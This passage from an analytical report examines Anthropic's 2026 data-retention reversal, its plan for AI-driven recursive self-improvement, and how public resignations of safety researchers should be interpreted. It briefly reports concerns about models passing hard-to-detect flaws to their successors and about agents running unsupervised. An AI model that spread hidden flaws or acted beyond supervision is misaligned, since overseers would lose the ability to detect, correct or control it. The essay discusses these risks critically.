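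Anthropic had predicted that its data retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes why customers objected. Some operated under laws that restrict who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. Others would have had to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts before another company could hold their data. thezvi mentions the rule among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent over three months.

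OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced a system that could look for misuse without retaining customers' data. A day later, CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* reported that Anthropic would let businesses keep the data on their own cloud systems. The report's anonymous source said the plan had been in development for months, with help from more than 100 customers, which would mean that OpenAI's announcement did not cause it.

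On 1 September, Anthropic confirmed the plan and went further, letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until the new system was ready. For these customers, Anthropic gave up the kind of monitoring it had just said was necessary. It still checked each request as it arrived, but it had called that method insufficient.

An early version of the permanent system arrived on 23 November. Customers still have to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for signs of an attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds any. The customer decides what to do, and Anthropic cannot see the conversations behind the alert. This should work well when an outsider has stolen a bank's login details, but probably less well when the customer's own staff are responsible or an attacker spreads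 a campaign across several companies.

The reversal was only partial. In late November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention remained the default for Mythos and Fable models, and zero data retention (ZDR) was a temporary option for businesses Anthropic had approved.

In his open letter, Zarkesh objected to Anthropic's "reversal of the decision to drop ZDR", which he blamed on competitive pressure. Dropping ZDR was the safety measure, but some summaries wrongly say he complained about it. The mistake is understandable, because ZDR protects customers' privacy and so sounds like a safeguard. His criticism of the temporary exemption is fair. It is less fair to the permanent system, which keeps most of the monitoring and addresses a real legal difficulty.

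### Recursive self-improvement as a business plan

Amodei called Claude's growing part in AI research ordinary business, but Anthropic gave it a larger role in the documents for its stock market listing. thezvi concluded from the October filing that the core business plan was "closing the loop", and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it did not manage this. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June post on recursive self-improvement (RSI), also uses the phrase, for a future stage in which AI agents can build and train models themselves.

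Anthropic also warned investors about this plan. Models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News quotes the filing, and new models might arrive too quickly for the company to test and protect them properly. The Romanian report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, relaying a TechCrunch article, describes stronger language in an amended version of 2 November. In that version, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to recognise significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and might fail again.

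The company added that none of its current models had crossed the RSP's threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, but that it might soon reach that threshold, according to its projections. The policy's limited duties to delay appear to begin at the same threshold, so they may soon be tested for the first time.

The prospectus also rejects self-improvement without supervision, so the plan does not openly contradict the company's safety policy. But supervision takes time, and if the company believes that slower automation means losing to its rivals, it has a commercial reason to supervise less whenever people become the bottleneck.

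A prospectus is an imperfect guide to what a company intends, because lawyers write it partly to protect the company from being sued. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 mentions of the "Company Purpose" in the first public version, which also warns that Anthropic might not achieve that purpose. The warning about falling behind competitors may likewise be legal caution. But Anthropic chose to tell investors that automated research is central to its success, and critics have good reason to take that seriously.

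Anthropic holds that the industry must slow down together. Thezvi reads the filing to mean that the company will bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of "pacing the frontier" has to apply to everyone. In June, Anthropic had similarly urged an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell its shares (Fortune, 2026).

The researcher Gary Marcus called that proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. He had a point, since a company loses nothing by offering to stop if all its competitors do. His criticism is less accurate now. In a 30 November essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It did so without waiting for its rivals.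 In the same essay, he rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* notes that after Amodei called for companies to release new capabilities more slowly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to keep up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The release is consistent with his argument, because he does not think one company should fall behind while others continue, but it also makes his call look less urgent than it sounded.

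### Where commerce prevailed and where safety did

Safety clearly prevailed when Anthropic voluntarily gave up sales. It did so with the Mythos delay, the biology filters, and the original retention rule, which it adopted despite expecting to lose business.

Anthropic put commercial interests ahead of safety when it temporarily restored ZDR, because customers' objections had changed since June but the threat had not. It also did so, more gradually, as it moved from staying near the frontier to leading it. Its plan to close the loop is another example if it meant what it told investors.

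Other decisions fit either reading. Export controls and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies may reduce the danger from authoritarian governments, but they also hold back competitors. A lab needs enormous computing power both to do safety research on frontier models and to sell more of them. The draft bill might reflect a well-founded fear of political abuse or a wish for weak enforcement. The dispute with the Defense Department was costly and apparently principled, but it was about how the military could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic should improve it.

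Most of Anthropic's clear sacrifices concern who may use a finished model and for what. The company has done much less to slow its development of new models, and Coxon and Zarkesh object mainly to the pace of that development. The main exception is the six-week delay, which is short compared with the four months Anthropic held back Mythos.

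## In theory, how should a lab's reputation for safety change what a resignation tells us?

Outsiders cannot see the training schedules and internal arguments that worried Coxon and Zarkesh, so they have to decide how far the resignations themselves should change their opinion of Anthropic. A little probability theory shows the assumptions behind two natural reactions. One is that if people are leaving even the careful lab, something must be badly wrong. The other is that the resignations tell us little, because a lab that recruits people who worry about AI will have some of them leave over those worries.

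### A resignation as evidence

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a lab has a serious failing that outsiders don't know about, such as managers releasing a model that safety staff had shown was dangerous. The observer's estimate of how likely this is before anyone resigns is called the prior probability. A public resignation should raise that estimate only if such resignations are more common at labs with a serious failing than at labs without one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common they are.

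Nobody has measured these quantities for AI labs, so the figures in this example and the ones that follow are illustrative. Suppose that 20 of 100 labs with a good reputation have a serious failing. In a given year, someone resigns publicly from 8 of those 20 labs (40 per cent) and from 8 of the other 80 (10 per cent), which makes the likelihood ratio 4. Half of the 16 labs with a resignation have a failing, so an observer who sees a resignation at one of these labs should raise their estimate of the chance that it has a failing from 20 to 50 per cent.

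If 100 labs had a worse reputation and 50 of them had a failing, then at the same rates people would resign publicly from 20 of those 50 and from 5 of the rest. When someone resigns publicly from one of these labs, the observer should raise the probability that it has a failing from 50 per cent to 80 per cent (20 out of 25).

Odds give the same answers more quickly:

odds after the resignation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

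Multiplying the odds by 4 raises a probability of 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to 50 per cent (1 to 1), and a probability of 50 per cent to 80 per cent (4 to 1).

Both estimates rise by 30 percentage points, but the trusted lab is now as likely as not to have a serious failing, while the less trusted lab very probably has one. A regulator whose threshold for opening an investigation was 60 per cent would investigate only the less trusted lab, although the evidence against each was equally strong. The rises are equal only because of the starting points in this example. With the same ratio, an observer who began at 5 per cent would reach 17 per cent, and one who began at 80 per cent would reach 94 per cent.

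A good reputation therefore justifies some benefit of the doubt if the lab earned it. If the reputation comes mostly from publicity, the starting figure of 20 per cent is too low, and so is the 50 per cent that follows from it.

The result also depends on what the observer wants to know. Coxon said in interviews that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so his resignation is poor evidence of a hidden failing and might count slightly against one. It is better evidence that someone who had helped build these models thought the whole race too dangerous to join.

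### How reputation changes the ratio

The calculation so far gives both labs the same likelihood ratio, but a lab's reputation affects whom it hires and what makes them leave.

A lab known for safety attracts people who are already worried about AI. After a frightening result or a run of bad news, some of them may decide that nobody should be building these systems. They would leave a well-run lab almost as readily as a badly run one. If 15 per cent of such labs with a serious failing have a public resignation in a year, and so do 10 per cent of those without, then a resignation multiplies the odds of a serious failing by only 1.5.

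The same lab also attracts people who believe in its mission. They may forgive missed deadlines, commercial compromises and a good deal of ordinary dishonesty because they think the alternative to their lab is worse. If they leave only over something serious, public resignations might occur at 10 per cent of labs with a serious failing and 1 per cent of the others, making them ten times as likely at a lab with a serious failing.

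| Likelihood ratio | Trusted lab, starting at 20% | Less trusted lab, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 71% | 91% |

The choice of ratio can matter more than the starting point. After a resignation, a trusted lab whose staff leave only over serious matters would look worse, at 71 per cent, than a less trusted lab whose staff leave for all sorts of reasons, at 60 per cent.

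Most labs probably employ both kinds of people. Suppose that 100 labs with a serious failing would produce 15 resignations by worried staff and 10 by believers in the mission, and that 100 labs without one would produce 10 and 1. The totals are 25 and 11, a ratio of about 2.3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 10 because worried staff account for most of the resignations at well-run labs. A resignation would then raise the probability of a serious failing at the trusted lab from 20 per cent to only 36 per cent. An observer who knows which kind of person has left can estimate that probability much more accurately.

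Records of what people did before they left would help show which ratio is more accurate. If general worry drives most public resignations, we would expect them to follow alarming news about AI from any lab, and the letters to describe mostly dangers that were already public. If grave failings drive them, we would expect them to cluster after particular decisions at the lab, and the people who left to have already objected to those decisions internally. An independent interviewer who promised confidentiality could ask them whether they had. A lab could also survey new recruits about how worried they were and later compare those who left with those who stayed.

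Measuring the ratio itself would be much harder, because it would require a record of public resignations across many labs, including years when nobody resigned, and reliable findings on whether each lab had a serious failing at the time. But there are few frontier labs, and people rarely investigate one where nothing seems wrong.

### Large labs and repeated resignations

A company's size matters too, because a large workforce will sooner or later have a public resignation. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 5,000 chance of resigning publicly in a given year if the lab has no serious failing, and a 4 in 5,000 chance if it has one. At a lab with 300 employees, the chance of at least one public resignation is about 6 per cent without a failing and 21 per cent with one, so a resignation is nearly four times as likely if there is a failing. At a lab with 5,000 employees, about Anthropic's size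 by late 2026, the chances are 63 and 98 per cent, so it is only about 1.6 times as likely. A public resignation from a large lab is therefore weak evidence of a serious failing. The number of people who resigned, the jobs they held and what they described are much more informative.

But multiple resignations are not independent evidence, because colleagues talk to one another and read the same news, and one widely reported resignation may encourage somebody who had already left quietly to explain why. If three resignations were independent and each had a ratio of 4, their combined ratio would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which would take an observer from 20 per cent to 94 per cent. Since they are not independent, the later resignations should be given a ratio closer to 1, unless they contain new information.

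### What a forfeited shareholding proves

A person who gives up valuable shares to resign is easier to believe than one who gives up nothing. The economics of signalling explains both why this is so and why the sacrifice is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be. In one example, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. Education is harder for the less productive workers, so each unit costs them 1, compared with 0.5 for the more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they are better off studying. The employer can then tell from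 education who is productive, and the same is true for any threshold between 1 and 2. If education cost everyone the same, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Forfeited shares can pass this test even though they are worth as much to an insincere critic as to a sincere one. Spence counted psychological costs as well as money, and staying in the job is harder on the sincere critic. Suppose the shares are worth 100. Someone who believes their work could help to kill people might give up as much as 120 to stop doing it, so they resign. Someone who mainly wants attention might give up only 30, so they stay. Resigning is then a costly signal, an act that is credible because its cost would probably deter someone who did not mean it.

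Giving up shares is not evidence of sincerity if the person who resigns gets something worth more in return, such as a well-paid job they could get only by criticising their old employer. So it is reasonable to ask what someone gained by resigning as well as what they lost. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and had no new job at the time, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

A researcher who resigns over a danger gives up as much if he is sincerely mistaken as if he is right, so his sacrifice is not evidence that he is right. Spence made a similar point about jobs, where a characteristic can be a useful signal for some kinds of work but not others, because the cost of acquiring it may be correlated with one ability and not another.

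To signal accuracy, a person would have to do something that is riskier for people who are wrong. One example is a dated forecast, which embarrasses the person who made it if it turns out to be wrong. Another is a statement to a regulator that carries a penalty for lying. Sharma did a little of this when he gave the titles of two internal documents. If they did not exist or were about something else, Anthropic could easily have said so.

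Spence also distinguished signals, which people can choose to send, from "indices", which they cannot change. The job a person held before resigning is closer to an index. However much someone gives up by resigning, they still have no firsthand knowledge of meetings they did not attend.

His model was about people who send signals too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth. That describes most people who resign over AI safety, since they are likely to do it only once. A lab can build one because it makes claims about safety every few months, and outsiders can judge each new claim by what the company did after the previous one.

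### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing something, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit, and loyal people usually try voice first.

A loyal workforce is one reason to think that a resignation from a lab with a strong mission might be strong evidence of a failing, perhaps as much as 10 times more likely at a lab with a failing than at one without. But loyalty also makes a year without resignations less reassuring. If public resignations occur each year at 40 per cent of labs with a failing and 10 per cent of the rest, a year without one should lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a trusted lab has a failing from 20 per cent to 14 per cent. If loyalty cuts those rates to 10 per cent and 1 per cent,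 the estimate should fall only to between 18 and 19 per cent.

Opportunities to object internally also make resignations harder to interpret. Anthropic, for example, has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. If such a channel works well, managers will correct some failings before anybody feels they have to leave, so there should be fewer public resignations. The people who do resign will often have raised their concern and found the company's answer inadequate, so their complaints should be better founded. A channel that works badly may also reduce resignations, because staff wait months for an answer while outsiders hear nothing. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a low number of resignations whether the channel works, but a company could help them by publishing how many reports it received and how many changed a decision, without revealing their contents.

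In a later essay, Hirschman recalled that he had first considered exit "generally costless", except for loyal members, while voice usually took time, effort and perhaps money. The opposite can be true at an AI lab, where unvested shares make exit expensive even for someone who feels no loyalty, and posting a thread takes an evening. Hirschman changed his mind about voice after the American protests of 1970 over the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, which reminded him that speaking out is not always a burden. A public letter can bring admiration, invitations and a sense of purpose, so the letter itself may be a weak signal of sincerity. Readers should give more weight to what the writer gave up to publish it.

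### When a safety reputation turns into a charge of hypocrisy

The likelihood model describes what an observer *should* conclude about a lab. People also judge organisations morally, and they may condemn a lab with a reputation for safety more harshly than a rival for the same failing.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the first of five studies in which Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale tested why people dislike hypocrites. In that study, 619 people read stories about an athlete taking banned drugs, a student cheating in an exam, an employee missing a deadline and a hiking club member being unfaithful. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. They found condemnation a more convincing sign of good conduct than a plain statement such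 as "I don't do that".

The advantage disappeared once the character turned out to be guilty. Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, found that people judged a hypocrite more negatively than someone who had directly lied about their own behaviour. But they judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned something while admitting that they sometimes did it themselves, no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Confessing to a different, equally serious offence did not help. The researchers concluded that people object to the false signal more than to the inconsistency.

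If people judge companies in the same way, Anthropic's warnings about careless AI development should help it until someone proves that it has been careless itself, and should then make the damage worse. Its admissions should protect it only where they are specific, and its 2023 remark about a balancing act disclosed no particular lapse.

Research on companies suggests that timing also matters. In *Corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) defined corporate hypocrisy as the belief that a firm "claims to be something that it is not". They found that people saw more hypocrisy when a company's statement about social responsibility came before the behaviour that contradicted it than when it came after. Anthropic published its commitments years before most of the conduct that critics now measure against them, so it is more exposed to charges of hypocrisy.

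*Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* (Wagner, Korschun and Troebs) identifies two ways a company can come to seem hypocritical, deceptive practice and mere inconsistency. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitment, which it announced openly in February 2026, is an example of inconsistency. An earlier footnote, which had weakened the commitment with little publicity, is easier to see as deceptive.

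A company can also attract suspicion by profiting from its good deeds. *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) reports six experiments with 4,732 people in the United States and Spain. In one, 601 people read about a resort owner who cared only about money. Those who read that he had cleaned a polluted beach and advertised it rated his morality 6.53 out of 9 on average. He scored 6.98 if he cleaned the beach and kept quiet, and 7.15 if he renovated his kitchen instead. His profit was the same each time. People seemed to think he was claiming credit without having made a sacrifice to earn it.

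This is close to the suspicion that safety is a marketing strategy for Anthropic, but the differences were small and did not always favour the purely selfish option. In an earlier version with 215 people, the owner who advertised his clean-up scored 6.68 and the one who built a private road for his guests scored about 6. The purely selfish owner scored higher only after a statistical adjustment for how much good each project did. But Alcala and colleagues (2022), in *Tainted altruism*, repeated two of the original experiments on mixed motives with 501 people and confirmed that observers approved less of someone who combined altruism with commercial interest than of someone who was purely selfish.

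Being open about limits does not always help. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology published a summary of research by Huppert and others on people who accept that some lies are justified. It describes admitting to moral nuance as even more damaging than hypocrisy. This seems to conflict with the kind treatment of honest hypocrites, but they still supported the rule they had broken, while people with a nuanced view had weakened it. If the same holds for companies, a lab may lose more trust by saying "we will pause only if our rivals do" than by promising to pause and hoping that nobody tests the promise. That would be an unfortunate incentive, because the public learns more from the conditional promise about what the lab will do.

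### Protection or liability

Car recalls offer a test outside the psychology laboratory. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The liability of good reputation*, compared two ideas about how a good reputation affects a carmaker that recalls a defective product. It might protect the company because people are slow to revise a favourable opinion, or it might hurt the company because a defect is more of a shock in a car that people expected to be good. Their results from recalls in the United States favoured the second idea, as respected carmakers suffered a larger market penalty.

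Buyers' earlier expectations can explain that without moral anger. If buyers had put the chance of a serious defect at 20 per cent for a respected maker and 50 per cent for another, a confirmed defect raises the first estimate by 80 percentage points and the second by only 50, so the respected maker loses more of its reputation.

Other management scholars compare a good record to insurance, since people who trust a company are more willing to treat a bad event as an accident. Both effects can be real. A recall establishes a defect, whereas a resignation letter usually contains an allegation or a worry. While the facts are unclear, people can reasonably interpret them in light of what they already believe, so a good reputation should protect the lab. Once documents or an investigation confirm a failing in what the lab is known for, the same reputation should count against it. A vague letter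 such as Sharma's should therefore damage a trusted lab less than a distrusted one, and a proven cover-up should damage it more.

Whether the reputation belongs to the lab or its product also matters. *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* (Majid and Rhee, 2018) found that a product's reputation can have the opposite effect from its maker's. A business that buys Claude because it writes good code may not care much about a broken safety promise, but someone who chose it because they trusted Anthropic might feel cheated.

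None of these studies is about AI labs, so the comparison is loose. The hypocrisy experiments mostly used short invented stories in which readers knew what the character had done. Researchers who study carmakers have decades of recalls to examine, and a faulty brake is much easier to identify than a reckless training run. Most of the research also covers the reactions of customers, investors or strangers, with little on employees. Scheidler and colleagues noted this gap when they studied whether staff see a double standard in how their employer spends money on good causes.

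What a resignation tells us depends partly on what the employee expected of the lab. *Attribute-based product reputation as a market signal* (Cavazos, Rutherford and Shahzad, 2023), a study of 17,879 recalls by 15 carmakers between 1967 and 2016, treats reputation as setting expectations inside a company as well as outside it. If the same is true of a lab known for safety, its staff may resign over a lapse that people at a rival would hardly notice. Their complaints could then be entirely accurate and still be weaker evidence of a serious failing.

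## Have resignations from Anthropic been read differently from resignations at rivals?

Anthropic's reputation for safety has affected how people interpret its resignations, but there is little sign that it determines how many people pay attention. Within five days, Coxon's thread had about 28 times as many views as the best-known resignation post from OpenAI. However, Sharma's resignation from Anthropic seven months earlier received far less notice than Coxon's.

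### Four departures from Google and OpenAI

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton had come to think general AI might be much closer than he once believed, and that he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. He did not accuse Google of behaving badly.

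Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month.

Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years in safety work. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling the race towards human-level AI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and saying that no lab had a solution to alignment.

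Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 with an essay in The New York Times. She objected to the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

### The audiences

The view counts below come from Lichtenberg, Mills, paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), and a PBS NewsHour broadcast on the website of TPT, a public television station.

| Post on X | Reported views | When counted |
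|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 70 million to 115 million | 9 September, the day after he posted |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million | 13 September |

These numbers are rough. Lichtenberg writes of "over 100 million accounts", but X counts repeat views, so the number of people was smaller. Sharma's total must also have grown after the first two days. Hinton and Hitzig spoke mainly through The New York Times, so there is no comparable figure for them.

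Even so, such problems cannot explain a gap as large as the one between Sharma and Coxon, who had both left the same company. Sharma also drew fewer reported views than Leike, although both had led safety teams and Sharma's employer had the stronger reputation for caution. If that reputation were enough to attract attention, Sharma should have had the larger audience.

Seniority doesn't explain the pattern either, because Coxon was the least prominent of the six. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the thread was his first post on X, so he could not have relied on an established following. The thread had about 700,000 likes when it had 140 million views.

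### Sharma and Hitzig in the same week

Sharma posted his letter on a Monday, and Hitzig's essay appeared two days later. Tech Brew (2026) treated both as examples of "loud quitting" by senior people at AI companies. It gave a single reason for Hitzig's resignation, "ChatGPT's new ad rollout", but for Sharma's it had to combine the interconnected crises he described, the unspecified pressures and his plan to study poetry.

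Hitzig described a decision and explained why it might do harm. In the passages Global News quotes, she wrote that people tell chatbots about their medical fears and relationship problems, and that advertising based on those confessions could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. Readers could check that the advertisements existed and then argue about her reasoning. Sharma's readers had to guess what he meant, so some discussed his motives instead. The difference in how people read the two resignations therefore probably owes more to what each wrote than to where they worked.

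Hitzig's essay may even have made Sharma's letter seem more specific. She had used the word "erosion" to describe her concern that OpenAI's principles might be giving way to the pursuit of user engagement, and Global News attributed much the same complaint to Sharma.

The companies were also quarrelling publicly. Anthropic had just attacked advertising in ChatGPT with a Super Bowl commercial, and Sam Altman had accused it of "doublespeak". Hitzig's resignation therefore helped Anthropic's case against OpenAI. Leike had similarly helped that case in 2024, when he left OpenAI over safety and then joined Anthropic.

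People who leave Anthropic over safety have no obviously more careful competitor to join, and none of the three who resigned publicly is known to have gone to another lab. Observers can easily read a move from OpenAI to Anthropic as a judgment on OpenAI, whereas leaving Anthropic without joining another lab can look more like a judgment on the whole industry.

### Leike, Adler and Coxon

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Both men thought their companies were developing AI too recklessly, but Leike accused his employer of putting products ahead of safety, while Coxon objected to the AI race itself.

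Adler is a closer match for Coxon. He too called the race a gamble, and he said that no lab had a solution to alignment, as Evan Hubinger would say of Anthropic about twenty months later. Adler came from OpenAI and Coxon from Anthropic, but comparing them is a poor test of whether the employer matters, because no audience figure is reported for Adler's post and a great deal had happened in AI by the time Coxon wrote his.

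Apart from Adler, the former OpenAI employees complained mostly about OpenAI itself. Landymore also cites Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left quietly after accusing the company, in an internal message, of turning his team into a propaganda arm. Sharma and Coxon mostly described problems that went beyond Anthropic, and even Zarkesh objected mainly to Anthropic's part in the race. People who treat an OpenAI resignation as a company scandal and an Anthropic resignation as a warning about AI may therefore be following what the former employees said.

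### Why the headlines named Anthropic

Coxon accused two companies in his thread and had spent nearly all of his career at OpenAI, but most headlines named only Anthropic. The headlines of Nolan, The Next Web, SiliconANGLE and Huamani use the phrase "Anthropic researcher", as does Huo's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Axios wrote of "Anthropic insiders", which also covered the two colleagues who had replied to him.

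The main reason was probably that he had just resigned from Anthropic. Reporters usually identify people by the job they are leaving. In 2025, for example, Fortune called Adler an OpenAI safety researcher, although his warning covered every lab. The headlines are therefore weak evidence that journalists were harder on Anthropic.

Coxon thought Anthropic was by far more responsible than OpenAI, but a person who saw only a headline would have associated his warning with Anthropic alone. Huo's report began with the presenter saying that Coxon feared "the company's work" could be disastrous, and mentioned OpenAI only afterwards. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) had a headline that counted his time at OpenAI as part of three years at Anthropic. Newport wanted both companies to stop building a certain kind of AI agent, but he named only Anthropic in the title of his blog post.

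The best direct evidence that Anthropic's reputation influenced the coverage comes from two reporters. Mills wrote that the company's cautious image made Coxon's departure "particularly striking". Nolan noted that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes", most of which had been aimed at OpenAI.

### "Even the careful lab"

Mills's remark comes close to the view that if someone resigns in alarm even from Anthropic, no lab can be trusted. This view would make little sense if the resignation were from another company. Those who hold it can point to Coxon's reasons for joining Anthropic and to Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

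But Coxon reported no hidden misconduct, so his resignation supports the narrower conclusion that one careful company may not be able to make a race safe by taking part in it.

The blogger paddo makes a version of the argument that does not depend on misconduct. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan for continuing to build AI. In paddo's view, this shows that the disagreement "was never about the facts". That goes too far, because although Amodei and Coxon agree about the danger, they may well disagree about what other companies would do if Anthropic stopped. That is also a factual question, even if nobody can answer it with confidence.

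This interpretation also requires someone to have already trusted Anthropic. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. The question was about AI companies in general, so some respondents may have thought better of Anthropic. But most people probably didn't see any lab as more careful than the others, so which one Coxon worked for would have made little difference to them.

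### Saying openly what others hide

Another interpretation is that Anthropic's staff are more candid. Nolan thought Coxon's resignation was unusual because current employees publicly confirmed part of it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical list of risks for investors in AI companies, included a company that let its employees post freely and might lose them if it stopped them from frightening everyone "on a random Tuesday".

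Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke plainly, but people at OpenAI spoke out too. Axios reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had warned days earlier that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's Marcus Williams put the risk at 70 per cent, far above Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, but reporters gave Hubinger's much more attention. This may be because Hubinger holds a senior position, or because he was replying directly to a former colleague.

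Others thought the candour showed that something was wrong with the company's culture. Newport wrote that Anthropic's staff were claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction and had "declared that they have no interest in stopping". Neither Hubinger nor Marks wrote that in the posts he quotes. Newport suspects that many people at the leading labs believe in a kind of technological salvation, in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it.

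He does not think current methods can produce superintelligence. He worries about agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks, and that run for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents and lose almost no revenue, but he gives no figures. If he is right, the staff are contributing to a real danger, even though they have described it badly.

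Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon is sincere and that many employees of frontier labs share his views. But he finds people at the labs, especially Anthropic, "out of touch", and says they work with "a religious energy". He thinks living among people who share their beliefs distorts their forecasts. That worry is reasonable for any close-knit group, and a good reason to seek outside opinions. But Hinton gave a similar estimate of the risk after a career in universities and at Google, so Anthropic's culture cannot be the only source of the belief.

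### Warnings as marketing

The Associated Press story in Fortune mentions a suspicion among cynics that warnings from AI companies are a way of advertising how powerful their products are. Axios reports a fuller version, in which Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour established companies like them.

The charge fits Anthropic especially well because the company has built its identity around such warnings, though other labs face it too. It also fits some complaints better than others. Hitzig's objection to advertisements in ChatGPT gave customers no reason to buy it, but a warning that an AI system may soon be able to "hack anything" also makes the system sound very capable, whichever lab the speaker has left.

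Coxon resigned while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so some people suspected a publicity stunt. The State of AI, a website, accepts that "doom talk has been good for Anthropic" but argues that the theory fails on the details, including communication before a listing. American securities law restricts how a company may promote itself at that stage, so secretly arranging a viral resignation would have been a serious legal risk. Coxon had also given up his Anthropic shares and called the company irresponsible. Nolan reported at the time that Anthropic might be worth close to $2 trillion when it listed, but the offer price in November valued it at no more than about $1.5 trillion. Many things affect a valuation, but one would not expect a lower figure after a successful stunt.

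Axios offers a different defence. Its reporters had spoken to dozens of people at these companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". Axios thought it would be reckless to ignore them because they had seen unreleased models. These conversations are good evidence that the fear is sincere but weaker evidence that it is justified, and Axios itself called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". A company can also benefit from a warning that its employees sincerely believe.

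The accusation about regulation comes mostly from supporters of the Trump administration and the technology industry. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes their theory that non-profits concerned with AI risk worked with Coxon and spread his comments to win favourable rules. They point to past ties between such groups and lab employees, which do exist. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, was once a security consultant to Anthropic. His organisation also received several donations that week, one of $40,000, but neither fact shows that anyone planned the resignation.

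Lambert points out that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted his thread. He suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety groups to help spread it, but has no proof. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, whether by coincidence or design. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and does not think it was a scheme to capture regulators. Coxon told the Journal that "a response like this is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture".

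Coxon would also be an odd lobbyist for Anthropic because he wants a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which would block what looks like a central part of the company's business plan. People who suspect Anthropic of seeking regulation that suits it have more reason to examine the draft bill it showed to Congress.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had criticised this kind of talk in June. The Executive Brief, citing a Business Insider article, reports that he mocked an unnamed lab, evidently Anthropic, for comparing AI to nuclear weapons and warning that self-improving AI could end humanity, then choosing to "race ahead anyway". He concluded that the company was practically asking the government to nationalise it. Coxon later made much the same complaint, but concluded that the company believed its own warnings and was taking an arrogant gamble.

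### Why Coxon's thread spread

By September, many people had heard about the break-in at Hugging Face. Leike had no comparable event to point to when he resigned in 2024. Rakesh Shah, a vice president at the cybersecurity company Quest Software, told the Journal that the Anthropic posts and the break-in had together changed how his customers thought, and that they now expected to be hacked. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried by September, partly because of the break-in. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI also announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem in mathematics.

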